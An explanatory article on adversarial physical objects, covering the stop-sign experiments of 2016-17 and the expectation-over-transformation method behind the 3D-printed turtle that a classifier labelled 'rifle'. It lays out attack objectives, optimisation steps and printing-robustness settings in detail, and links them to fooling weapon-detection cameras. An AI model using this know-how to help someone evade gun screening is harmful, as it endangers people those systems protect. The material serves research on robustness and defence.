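# Adversarial physical objects and camera-based weapon detection

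## What an adversarial object is, and why changing viewpoints were an obstacle

An adversarial object is a physical thing with colouring or shape optimised to make an image-recognition model misidentify it, while people still see what it is. The best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a standard image classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles. Such objects are a physical form of adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers first studied adversarial examples as image files, and they became a security concern when recognition models began to steer cars and screen school corridors for guns.

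An adversarial object could make a gun-detection camera system miss a real gun or report one where somebody is carrying something harmless. Both errors depend on whether a pattern computed for one picture still works when the object turns and the lighting and the camera's position change. Researchers disagreed about this in 2016 and 2017, and their dispute led to the turtle.

### Classifiers and detectors

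A digital image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A classifier multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using constants that training has fixed, and arrives at one score *z* for each label in its vocabulary. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the classifier's output as a probability distribution over labels, given the input image. The probabilities sum to one, so the probability of "rifle" can rise only if those of other labels fall. Such a classifier also cannot abstain. Given a photograph of an empty corridor, it still divides the probability among its labels.

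A detector instead returns a list of boxes, one around each object it finds, each with a label and a confidence. Two detectors recur in this literature. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each region. YOLO lays a grid over the image, and each cell predicts boxes and labels near it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) examined a version of YOLO with a grid of 7 × 7 cells on an image of 448 × 448 pixels. Neither design places its boxes exactly. The usual test counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, is at least 0.5, so a box can be well out of place and still count, which matters for attackers.

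Security cameras need detectors because a gun fills so little of the frame. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists the gun's small size among the main difficulties, along with poor video, changing light and objects that resemble guns. A single label for a whole corridor scene would mostly describe the corridor. Engineers can use a classifier to locate a gun by sliding a window across the frame and classifying each crop, but *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) says this is very slow and requires a lot of computation. In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning*, Olmos, Tabik and Herrera (2017) compared sliding windows with region proposals. Their best detector raised the alarm after five correct detections in a row, and did so in 27 of 30 video scenes. The two-stage system of 2025 uses both kinds of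 model, first classifying a video as containing a gun and only then running a detector to locate the gun.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier output a label of their choosing. Most later work turns this round, fixing how large the change may be and pushing the chosen label as high as it will go. In the notation of Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the attacker solves

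$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

Here *x* is the original image, written as *d* numbers between 0 and 1, *x′* is the altered image and *y*ₜ is the target label. The budget *ε* limits the size of the change, and *p* determines how that size is measured. With *p* = ∞, each number must change by less than *ε*, and with *p* = 2, *ε* limits the straight-line distance between the two images. Taking the logarithm keeps the slope usable while the probability of "rifle" is still tiny, and the best image stays the same because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does.

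The gradient of log *P* with respect to the image makes the problem tractable. For every pixel value, it gives the rate at which the target's log-probability would change if that value increased slightly. Software computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's constants, but the attacker keeps those fixed and adjusts the image. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel value by *ε* in the direction that raises the target's log-probability. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that would work. Iterative versions take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each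 time and clipping the result to the budget.

Small optimised changes to an image can fool a classifier far more effectively than heavy random noise. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The effect depends on the direction of the change, and an attacker without the gradient would almost never find an effective direction by chance.

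A white-box attacker has access to the model and its gradient. A black-box attacker can't see the model's internals and must either estimate the gradient from its outputs or build the example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. When Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between digit classifiers, examples built on one induced an error of 2% to 87% on another, depending on the pair. Attacks also differ in their goal. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, as in the formula above, while an untargeted attack only lowers the probability of the true label and accepts any other label in its place.

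A detector can report nothing at all, which gives an attacker a further choice. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hiding attack" for making a detector miss an object that is there, and "appearing attack" for making it report an object that is not. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) contains one of each, under other names. In the hiding attack, a poster or a set of stickers on a real stop sign caused the detector to ignore the sign. In the appearing attack, which was preliminary work, stickers that a passer-by would hardly notice caused it to report a stop sign where there was none. In weapon screening, a hiding attack would lead to an unreported gun and an appearing attack to a false alarm. A classifier's mistake about a turtle is more relevant to the false alarm, though it was not a test of a detector.

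### The dispute of 2016–17

These attacks assume that the attacker can give the model an image file directly. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues tested printed images instead. They altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, using the fast gradient sign method and two iterative variants. They printed the results, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. The model still mislabelled a large fraction of them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the printouts also fooled an image-recognition app on a phone. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that images made with the fast gradient sign method, the crude one-step approach, were the ones that tended to survive.

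The set-up favoured the attacker, however. According to Athalye and colleagues, software used printed QR codes to warp, crop and resize each photograph into a square the same size as the source image before classification. The views were close to head-on. Kurakin's team did not test rotation, skew or zoom, or try to obtain a chosen label from the printouts. Adversarial changes also do not always survive printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with six images and 113 phone photographs, with changes capped at limits from 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. Printing wiped out the changes made by ordinary methods, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. Attacks optimised to account for printing distortion did survive, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero.

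Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a camera on a car keeps moving. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car's passenger window, varying the distance, angle and lighting. For 100 of these photographs, they computed altered signs meant to fool YOLO, using the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy's team had used. To show that even a strong attack fails, they let the fast gradient sign method change pixel values by up to 51 steps out of 255, far more than an attacker who cared about subtlety would use. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them again from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which correspond to a few metres from a full-sized sign. YOLO's detection rates were as follows.

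| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 m but had no measurable effect at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues also calculated a destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that fail once printed and photographed. For the iterative attack, it rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. The evidence at 1.5 m is weaker than it appears, because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs there. The altered L-BFGS signs also scored higher than the unaltered ones, which is almost certainly noise.

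Lu and colleagues also built patterns against a separate traffic-sign classifier, using 30 signs, and ran YOLO on the printouts. The fast-sign patterns, however, did more damage at the longer distance. YOLO detected 47% of them at 0.5 m but only 7% at 1.5 m, compared with 67% and 30% of clean signs. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the patterns' coarser texture, which a camera can still resolve from farther away. They therefore claimed that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which a moving camera soon leaves, and not simply that distance protects the detector.

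Lu and colleagues then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign, mounted a camera on a car's windscreen and drove towards the sign several times while YOLO processed two frames a second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and got all the others right. A small indoor test suggested that angle also matters. From about 20 cm away, one camera angle consistently produced the label "toilet", and every other angle produced "stop sign". Lu and colleagues reasoned that a car could take a running majority vote over its frames and ignore such errors. That argument is persuasive for a hiding attack on a sign that stays in view for several seconds, but less so for an appearing attack on a system that raises an alarm after a handful of frames.

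The larger gap in the argument was that each attack was optimised on a single photograph. None was optimised to work at both 0.5 m and 1.5 m, so the failure to find a pattern that did says little about whether one exists. The paper also acknowledged that much of the optimisation targeted parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs, and that angle had been tested only in passing. It ended by asking whether anyone could make examples "adversarial for many or most viewing conditions", and suggested that if not, the whole subject might become little more than a curiosity.

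Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, replied on OpenAI's website within about a week. He conceded that altered pictures were fragile. Magnifying one of a cat by a factor of 1.002 was enough to change the classifier's answer from "desktop computer" back to "tabby cat". But when he optimised one picture over many random scales and rotations together, it still fooled the classifier under all of them. This result still involved only an image file and a classifier.

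Lu and colleagues argued the second point further that October. Evtimov and colleagues had made physical stop signs that a classifier misread from a range of positions, but they had cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it, and cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and slant. When Lu's team ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos, both detectors found the doctored signs about as well as real ones. A detector places its box slightly differently each time, so a pattern has to keep working when it is shifted and rescaled inside the box, as well as through all the changes the camera introduces.

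Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) overturned their own negative result in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They optimised a pattern over frames from a dozen videos of a camera approaching stop signs, and printed three versions. The two milder ones had little reliable effect on the road. With the most heavily altered one, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. The effect also depended on the background. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN detected a brighter print of the heavy pattern in 1 of 35 frames, but against open sky at close range it detected the same print in 22 of 24. Lu and colleagues suspected that tiny changes work by adding up numerically across many pixels, which any resampling disrupts, whereas large visible ones work as patterns that the network recognises. That would explain why a pattern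 has to be so conspicuous to keep working as the viewpoint changes.

Better attacks on signs followed quickly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* reports that its poster fooled YOLO in 72.5% of outdoor video frames, and Faster R-CNN, which it was not designed to attack, in 40.2%. Zhao and colleagues reached success rates of up to 92.4%, at distances from 1 to 25 m and angles of up to 60° to either side. These rates count frames or trials under chosen conditions, and a stop sign is easy to attack in one respect, because it is flat and faces the road. When a solid object turns, parts of its surface disappear and others come into view, which stretching or tilting a flat picture cannot reproduce. The harder question is whether a single fixed colouring can fool a model from most viewpoints when anyone can pick the object up and turn it over.

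## How the 3D-printed turtle was designed

A single fixed colouring can fool a classifier from most viewpoints if its designer optimises it for many viewpoints at once. Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, of the research group LabSix, demonstrated this with the turtle in October 2017 and published the final paper in 2018. They took an existing 3D model of a turtle, changed only its texture (the colour pattern on its surface) and had the result printed in colour.

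LabSix picked the target label, "rifle", at random, and the method is not specific to guns. In its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the group claimed that the process works for arbitrary 3D models and gave a second example, a baseball that the classifier labelled "espresso".

The team designed the turtle using expectation over transformation (EOT), a white-box attack. They used this attack against Inception v3, the classifier from the 2016 printed-image experiments.

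### Optimising for many views at once

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye uses a photograph of a cat and the target label "guacamole" to show the difference between optimising for one view and for many. For the single view, he let each pixel value change by at most 2/255 of the full range and minimised the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the target label. After 10 optimisation steps the loss was 4.19, or a probability of about 1.5%. The probability was about 56% after 20 steps and above 99% after 100. But when he rotated the optimised picture by 22.5°, the classifier no longer labelled it "guacamole".

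Athalye then changed the loss so that, at every step, his code made 10 copies of the picture, rotated each by a random angle of up to 45° in either direction, classified them and averaged their losses. After 300 steps, he had one picture that the classifier labelled "guacamole" with high confidence even when he rotated it. He had also raised the limit on the change to each pixel from 2 intensity levels to 8. He chose both limits for the demonstration, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure how much more a picture must change to withstand rotation.

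Drawing new random angles at every step matters. The first version of the EOT paper, which Athalye wrote with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI in July 2017, compared three ways of making a cat picture that the classifier would label "oil filter" at any magnification from 1 to 5 times. Optimising the picture at its original size made it work only at that size. Averaging over five fixed magnifications (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) made it work at those five but not in between. The picture worked over the whole range only when Athalye and Sutskever sampled magnifications from the continuous range. The second method failed at magnifications such as 2.5 because the optimisation didn't include them, much as a model that memorises its training examples fails on new ones.

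In these tests, the researchers altered only the part of the picture that contained the cat. This restriction makes the attack harder and resembles the situation of someone who controls an object but not the room around it.

Evtimov and colleagues designed their altered stop signs by optimising over a fixed set of photographs taken by hand. Athalye and colleagues objected that this method requires many photographs for each new object. They added that it doesn't extend to three-dimensional objects, since a photograph of a turtle gives no simple rule for how each pixel would change if somebody repainted the shell. A renderer, which is software that draws a 3D model from a given viewpoint, can provide both the views and the rule.

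### The objective

For a solid object, EOT searches for the texture that solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) \;-\; \lambda \,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big]$$

Here *x* is the original texture, a flat image whose numbers lie between 0 and 1, and *x′* is the altered texture, the only thing the optimisation may change. A transformation *t* is everything that turns a texture into one particular picture: the turtle's pose, the camera's distance, the background, the lighting and the noise. The resulting picture, *t*(*x′*), goes into the classifier. *T* is the probability distribution from which the software draws these transformations, and 𝔼 with *t* ~ *T* below it means the average over those draws. *P*(*y*ₜ | *t*(*x′*)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label, "rifle". (The subscript in *y*ₜ stands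 for "target", not the transformation.) The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and *λ* sets how heavily that difference counts.

The first term averages log-probabilities across views. In their results, Athalye and colleagues instead report adversariality, the fraction of views in which the attack succeeds. That fraction is useless for optimisation because a tiny change to the texture usually doesn't switch any label, so the gradient is zero. Averaging plain probabilities would give a gradient but wouldn't penalise uneven results. For example, if one texture gives "rifle" a probability of 50% in each of two views, and another gives it 99% in one view and 1% in the other, the plain average is 50% for both. The average of the natural logarithms is −0.69 for the first texture and −2.31 for the second, so the first scores much higher.

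The logarithm also gives more weight to views where the attack is failing. With softmax probabilities, log *P* rises with the target's score at a rate of 1 − *P*, which is 0.99 when *P* is 1% but only 0.01 when *P* is 99%. Once the attack succeeds in a view, that view has little further influence on the texture.

The second term compares rendered views because people see the texture only on the object. A texture is the object's skin laid out flat, with some areas stretched and others squeezed. One texture pixel on top of the shell might cover several pixels of the picture, while one under a flipper might hardly ever appear. Comparing flat textures would count a change to either pixel equally, whereas comparing rendered views weights each change by how much it shows. Both views, *t*(*x′*) and *t*(*x*), use the same transformation, so they have the same pose and background and differ only because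 of the repainting.

The LAB colour space describes a colour by its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Equal distances in this space look roughly equal to people, which isn't true of distances between red, green and blue values. The vertical bars with the subscript 2 denote the straight-line distance over all the pixels. Athalye and colleagues squared this distance in their October 2017 draft but not in the published version. Squaring penalises large changes heavily while adding almost no penalty for slight ones.

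LAB distance is only a proxy for human judgement. Athalye and colleagues say that many of their examples are indistinguishable from the originals but that others are visibly altered. They require only that people can still clearly identify the object, so an adversarial turtle may look oddly painted.

A single-image attack can enforce its limit on the change by clipping. EOT also began with a hard limit, which required the average distance between rendered views of the original and altered textures to stay below *ε*. Enforcing that limit would mean finding, after every step, the nearest texture whose average distance over all views is small enough, which is difficult to calculate. Athalye and colleagues instead added the distance to the objective as a penalty.

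The disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance how visible a change a given *λ* will produce, so they had to try several values. For the simulated objects, they tested four for each pair of object and target label, and report keeping the smallest *λ* that still gave 90% adversariality on 100 views not used in the optimisation. "Smallest" may be a slip, because a larger *λ* in their objective means a subtler change, so the largest value that passed would have been the natural choice.

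### Why an ordinary renderer was enough

As in any white-box attack, a backward pass through the classifier gives the gradient with respect to the rendered picture. To improve the texture, the optimisation must carry that gradient back from the picture to the texture, but standard renderers don't calculate gradients.

Athalye and colleagues got round this by noticing that rendering becomes very simple once the pose is fixed. Every pixel of the picture is then a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. For a texture written as a long column of numbers *x*, the whole picture is

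$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

where *M* is a table of weights (a matrix) and *b* holds the values that don't depend on the texture, such as the background colour around the turtle.

The weights come from geometry. For each pixel of the picture, the renderer works out which point on the turtle's surface the camera would record there, and where that point lies on the flat texture. It rarely falls exactly on the centre of a texture pixel. A common solution is bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest pixels and gives more weight to the closer ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives the formula in connection with a different attack:

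$$r = \sum_{n} x_n \,(1 - |u - u_n|)(1 - |v - v_n|)$$

Here *r* is the value of the pixel in the picture, (*u*, *v*) is the point on the texture, and the sum runs over the four texture pixels around it, each with value *xₙ* and position (*uₙ*, *vₙ*). Suppose the point is at column 10.25 and row 7.5. The two pixels in column 10 each get a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and the two in column 11 each get 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The four weights add up to 1. If the optimisation brightens one of the column-10 pixels by 0.1, the pixel in the picture brightens by 0.0375, whatever colours the other three have, so the relation is linear. The paper doesn't specify the interpolation rule, but any fixed set of weights would also give a linear relation.

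The input to Inception v3 is a picture of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers, so *M* has 268,203 rows. Almost every entry is zero, because each pixel of the picture depends on only a few texture pixels. The rows for background pixels are entirely zero, and *b* supplies the colour.

The backward step uses the same weights to convert rates for the picture into rates for the texture. If *g* is the list of picture rates from the classifier's backward pass, the texture rates are *M*ᵀ*g*, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns exchanged. The rate for each texture pixel is the sum of the rates of the picture pixels it helped to colour, each multiplied by the texture pixel's weight in that picture pixel, so it is zero for texture pixels on the far side of the turtle.

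Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to return the texture position for each pixel and built *M* from those positions, so they never had to differentiate the renderer itself. In the October 2017 draft they describe rendering as highly nonlinear, which is also correct, because the image depends nonlinearly on the pose. For example, parts of the turtle's surface abruptly appear or disappear as it turns. But the optimisation never adjusts the pose. It samples a pose, computes *M* and *b* for it, and changes only the colours. An attacker who wanted to optimise the shape would have to deal with those abrupt changes, and later attacks used differentiable renderers, which supply gradients for more of the rendering process.

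The linear model describes a simple renderer. Changing the brightness of the light keeps the model linear, since that only multiplies the colour values or adds to them. Light that bounces from one part of the object to another would make the model nonlinear, because such light multiplies the colours of the two surfaces together.

### The optimisation loop

With these pieces in place, the procedure repeats five steps, starting from the original texture.

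1. The software draws a batch of transformations from *T*, and the renderer supplies *M* and *b* for each new pose.
2. The software computes every view as *Mx′* + *b*, applies the random changes in lighting, colour and noise, and gives the views to the classifier.
3. For each view, it takes the log-probability of "rifle" and subtracts the colour penalty. It then averages the results over the batch.
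4. It computes the gradient of that average with respect to the texture, going backwards through the classifier and then through each view's matrix.
5. It moves the texture a small step in the direction that raises the average, clips every value to the range from 0 to 1, and returns to the first step.

The procedure works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. A computer can't evaluate the true average over *T*, which covers infinitely many views, but it can average the gradients over a random batch of them. This estimate is correct on average, and its errors tend to cancel over many steps. Training a model on small random batches of images relies on the same principle.

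Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views. *M* and *b* are slow to compute, so the team reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step and added at least 8 new views. With maximum reuse, five consecutive steps use 72 different views, compared with 200 if every batch were completely new.

A large batch makes each step more reliable. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026), a paper on generating 3D models, gives the standard result that averaging the gradient over *K* independently chosen cameras divides its variance by *K*. With 40 views, the typical error is therefore √40, or about 6, times smaller than with one. The paper also found that pairing each camera with one on the opposite side didn't reduce the variance further. Reusing poses weakens the benefit over several steps, because the error from an unrepresentative set of poses persists until new ones replace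 them.

### Modelling light, cameras and printing

A printed turtle differs from a rendered one, and nobody could write down the exact distribution of photographs that people might take of it. Athalye and colleagues used a crude approximation. They drew each property independently from a wide range, with every value equally likely, and then added random noise to the pixels. Colour and brightness values run from 0 to 1.

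| Property of the view | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Solid background colour, per channel | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, amount added | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied by | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, amount added | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel, multiplied by | 0.7 to 1.3 |
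| Standard deviation of pixel noise | 0 to 0.1 |

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" lists the first four properties for simulated objects and adds the other five for printed ones. The brightness factor alone can turn a mid-tone of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, into anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The noise can have a standard deviation of up to about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, so a pattern that depended on exact pixel values would fail.

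The rows for individual colour channels mainly cover printing errors. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors that varied from print to print, even with the best commercial colour 3D printing available to them. Red, green and blue are scaled separately, so a grey of 0.5 might come out with 0.35 red and 0.65 blue, and the pattern must still fool the classifier.

Sharif and colleagues, who made eyeglass frames that fooled a face-recognition model in 2016, instead used a colour map to allow for their printer's limited and inaccurate colours. Such a map can correct consistent errors, but not those that vary between prints. A pattern designed to tolerate colour errors needs larger changes, because it must work under a wide range of tints. Athalye and colleagues predicted that a more accurate printer, or a finer model of its colours, would have allowed a subtler pattern on the turtle.

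The rotation range covers every orientation, but the farthest camera is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, so the turtle is always about the same size in the picture. It also stays near the centre, in front of a single flat colour. These choices suit somebody photographing a held-up object at close range much better than they suit a camera in a corridor, where the distance to an object may shrink to a small fraction of what it was as its carrier approaches.

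Later work has kept the same basic approach but added more transformations. For instance, *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) varies the pose, distance and viewpoint during rendering, then adjusts the contrast and blur of the rendered image.

### A worked example with two pixels

A small example shows the trade-offs in EOT. Suppose a texture has two pixels, and the classifier's score for "rifle" is three times the first pixel of the picture minus the second. In pose one, the picture shows the texture pixels in order. In pose two, the object has turned and they appear in reverse order. The attacker may change each texture pixel by at most 1.

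An attacker who considers only pose one would raise the first pixel and lower the second, each as far as possible, for a change of (1, −1). This raises the "rifle" score by 3 × 1 − (−1) = 4. In pose two, the same change appears as (−1, 1) and lowers the score by 4, so the pattern works against the attacker once the object turns.

EOT averages the gradients instead. For pose one, the gradient with respect to the texture is (3, −1). For pose two, it is (−1, 3), because the second texture pixel now occupies the position with weight 3. This reordering is the toy version of multiplying by *M*ᵀ. The average is (1, 1), so the best change is to raise both pixels by 1, which raises the score by 3 − 1 = 2 in each pose.

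| Change to the texture | Gain in pose one | Gain in pose two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), optimised for pose one | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| (1, 1), optimised for both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2), with twice the limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No change within the limit could do better in both poses, because the average gain is the sum of the two changes and neither can exceed 1. Making the attack work in the second pose too has therefore halved the gain in the first. An attacker who wants to gain 4 in each pose must change each pixel by 2, twice the original limit.

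The two poses conflict because they need different colours on the same piece of surface. *HarmoGS* (2026), a paper on building 3D scenes from photographs, describes such conflicts between views that share parameters, and notes that optimising one view at a time only delays the conflict until a later step samples the other view. In the toy example, applying the fast gradient sign method to one pose at a time would add (1, −1) in the first step and (−1, 1) in the second, returning the texture to where it started. Ordinary gradient steps wouldn't cancel completely, but they would zigzag. Averaging within each batch resolves the conflict before the texture changes.

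A real turtle's texture allows much more freedom than this. It has many pixels, and views from directly above and directly below share almost none of them, so the optimisation can colour those two areas independently. Most of the conflict is between views that show the same area at different angles, positions and sizes. A real classifier isn't linear either, and a texture needs only enough gain in each view to give "rifle" the highest score. Giving up some gain in a view where "rifle" leads comfortably may therefore leave the label unchanged.

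### What a wider distribution costs

Athalye and colleagues describe the same trade-off. An adversarial image generally needs larger changes to withstand a wider range of transformations. For example, making an image robust to rotations of up to 30° takes less alteration than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Solid objects usually need larger changes to their texture than flat images do. This is consistent with road tests by Lu's team, in which only the most heavily altered stop sign reliably affected a detector.

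EOT can also fail completely. If *λ* is too high, or the hard limit too low, no permitted texture will fool the classifier. If the distribution of transformations is too broad, no texture will fool it, however large the change. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. In the linear model, *M* is then zero, so the picture doesn't depend on the texture.

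A moderate range of distortions may work better than a very wide one. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested random distortions of image files as a way to fool models other than the one used to build the attack. As the maximum strength of one kind of distortion was raised from 0.05 to 0.5 of the image's width, the success rate peaked at about 76%, at a strength of around 0.3. The experiment tested transfer between models, not changes of viewpoint, so it supports the point only by analogy.

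Even a successful optimisation gives no guarantee about views outside the chosen distribution. Suppose the toy example had a third pose, with the first texture pixel out of sight and the second in the position with a weight of −1. The change (1, 1), which raised the score by 2 in each of the other poses, would lower it by 1 in this one. The optimisation did not include this pose, so the loss did not affect which change it selected.

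Including the third pose doesn't help in this case. The average gradient over all three poses is (2/3, 1/3). Both components are still positive, so EOT again gives (1, 1), with gains of 2, 2 and −1. The average gain of 1 is the best available, but it includes a loss at the third pose. The logarithm in the real objective partly counteracts such losses by giving more weight to failing views. It can't rule them out, because EOT optimizes an average over the distribution and doesn't guarantee the result for any particular view.

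*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports that objects optimised with EOT still failed under some of the transformations in its tests. It proposes instead a method called maxima over transformation (MaxOT), which searches for the transformations under which the attack does worst and then optimises the object against those. The rationale is that an object that withstands the most harmful transformations will also withstand milder ones.

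That argument holds only if some object can withstand them all. In the toy example with three poses, no change raises the score in every pose. Raising it in pose three requires lowering the second pixel. To raise it in pose two as well, the attacker would have to lower the first pixel by more than three times as much, which would reduce the score in pose one. The best worst-case gain is therefore zero, which the attacker gets by leaving the texture unchanged. An attacker who needs every view may find no solution. The average is the better objective if most views are enough.

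For a printed object, the true distribution also depends on the printer, the room and the camera, none of which the attacker has modelled exactly. Athalye and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs a stronger guarantee should model the viewing conditions more precisely. They kept their rough approximation, had the turtle printed, and photographed it from many sides to test whether the approximation was good enough.

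## What the turtle experiment measured and what it left untested

Inception v3 labelled the printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and the printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. Athalye and colleagues had first tested EOT on far more flat pictures and simulated solid objects. All the tests used Inception v3, which correctly labels 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

### Flat pictures, simulated objects and printed ones

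For the flat pictures, the team took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, drew a random target label for each and optimised the picture with EOT. They then tested each picture under 1,000 new random transformations, which rotated it by up to 22.5° either way, rescaled it to between 0.9 and 1.4 times its size, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise. Mean adversariality, the share of these views classified as the target label, was 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The October 2017 draft also gives the lowest value for any picture, 80.1%.

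The simulated objects came from ten 3D models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. Athalye's team drew 20 random target labels for each model, which gave 200 textures, and rendered each textured object in 100 random poses. Mean adversariality was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The random choice of poses explains little of that spread, because 100 poses of an object with a true rate of 83% would give a standard deviation of only about 4 points. The textures therefore differed in quality, and EOT usually produced a highly adversarial object but occasionally failed. In the draft, which used five models and 100 textures, the mean was 84.0%, but the worst texture scored 0%.

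Some of the failures may reflect limited tuning. The team had only four values of *λ* to choose from, and the final mean was well below its 90% threshold, so it can't have reached that threshold for every pair of model and target. An attacker who spent longer on tuning might have done better.

| Test | Objects | Views of each | Target label | Another wrong label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
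| Flat pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 random | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Simulated objects | 200 | 100 random | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 1 | 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 1 | 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The gap between 96.4% and 83.4% reflects more than the addition of a third dimension, because the attack on the solid objects also had to work under every possible rotation. Some wrong labels would have occurred without the attack, since Inception v3 recognised the unaltered simulated objects in only 68.8% of poses. But it gave those objects the target label in only 0.01% of poses, so adversariality measures the attack much better than the plain error rate does.

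For the printed objects, the team counted any of ImageNet's five turtle labels as correct. They reported that the classifier recognised the unaltered turtle and baseball in every one of a large number of photographs. The altered versions differed by 23 points, but two objects are too few to show whether the shape, the target label or the printing caused the difference. A second print of the same turtle might have scored differently, since the team had found that colour errors varied from print to print.

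### "At every viewpoint"

The caption under the paper's first picture describes the turtle as "adversarially perturbed to classify as a rifle at every viewpoint", but 18 of the 100 photographs in the paper's test produced some other label. The caption could be describing the goal of the optimisation. LabSix's announcement can't be read that way, because it presents as a result that the classifier labels the turtle "rifle" at every viewpoint and the baseball "espresso" at every angle. The measured rate for the baseball was 59%.

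A footnote to the caption links to a video in which, according to Athalye's team, the classifier consistently labels the turtle "rifle". This claim and the 82% figure can both be accurate, because a video follows one path around an object, with nearly identical neighbouring frames, and can easily miss the views where the texture fails.

The 82% also may not hold across all viewpoints. According to another footnote, the photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, so the team did not call the viewpoints random. In a random sample, every viewpoint has a known chance of selection, so the share of successes estimates the share over all viewpoints with a calculable error. If the 100 photographs had been independent random draws, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 88% for the turtle and from about 49% to 68% for the baseball. Those intervals don't apply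 here because they leave out the effect of where people chose to stand.

That effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a texture works in 95% of views from above and 50% of views from below. Someone who takes 70 photographs from above and 30 from below should expect a rate of 81.5%, while someone who splits them evenly should expect 72.5% with the same object and classifier. The classifier recognised the unaltered prints every time but the unaltered simulated objects in only 68.8% of random poses, which hints that the photographs favoured easy views. This evidence is weak because the simulated figure averages over ten models and the printed one covers two.

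The 82% figure accurately describes those 100 photographs. It leaves little doubt that the texture survived printing and worked from many angles, but it is a poor estimate of how often the turtle would fool the same classifier in other settings.

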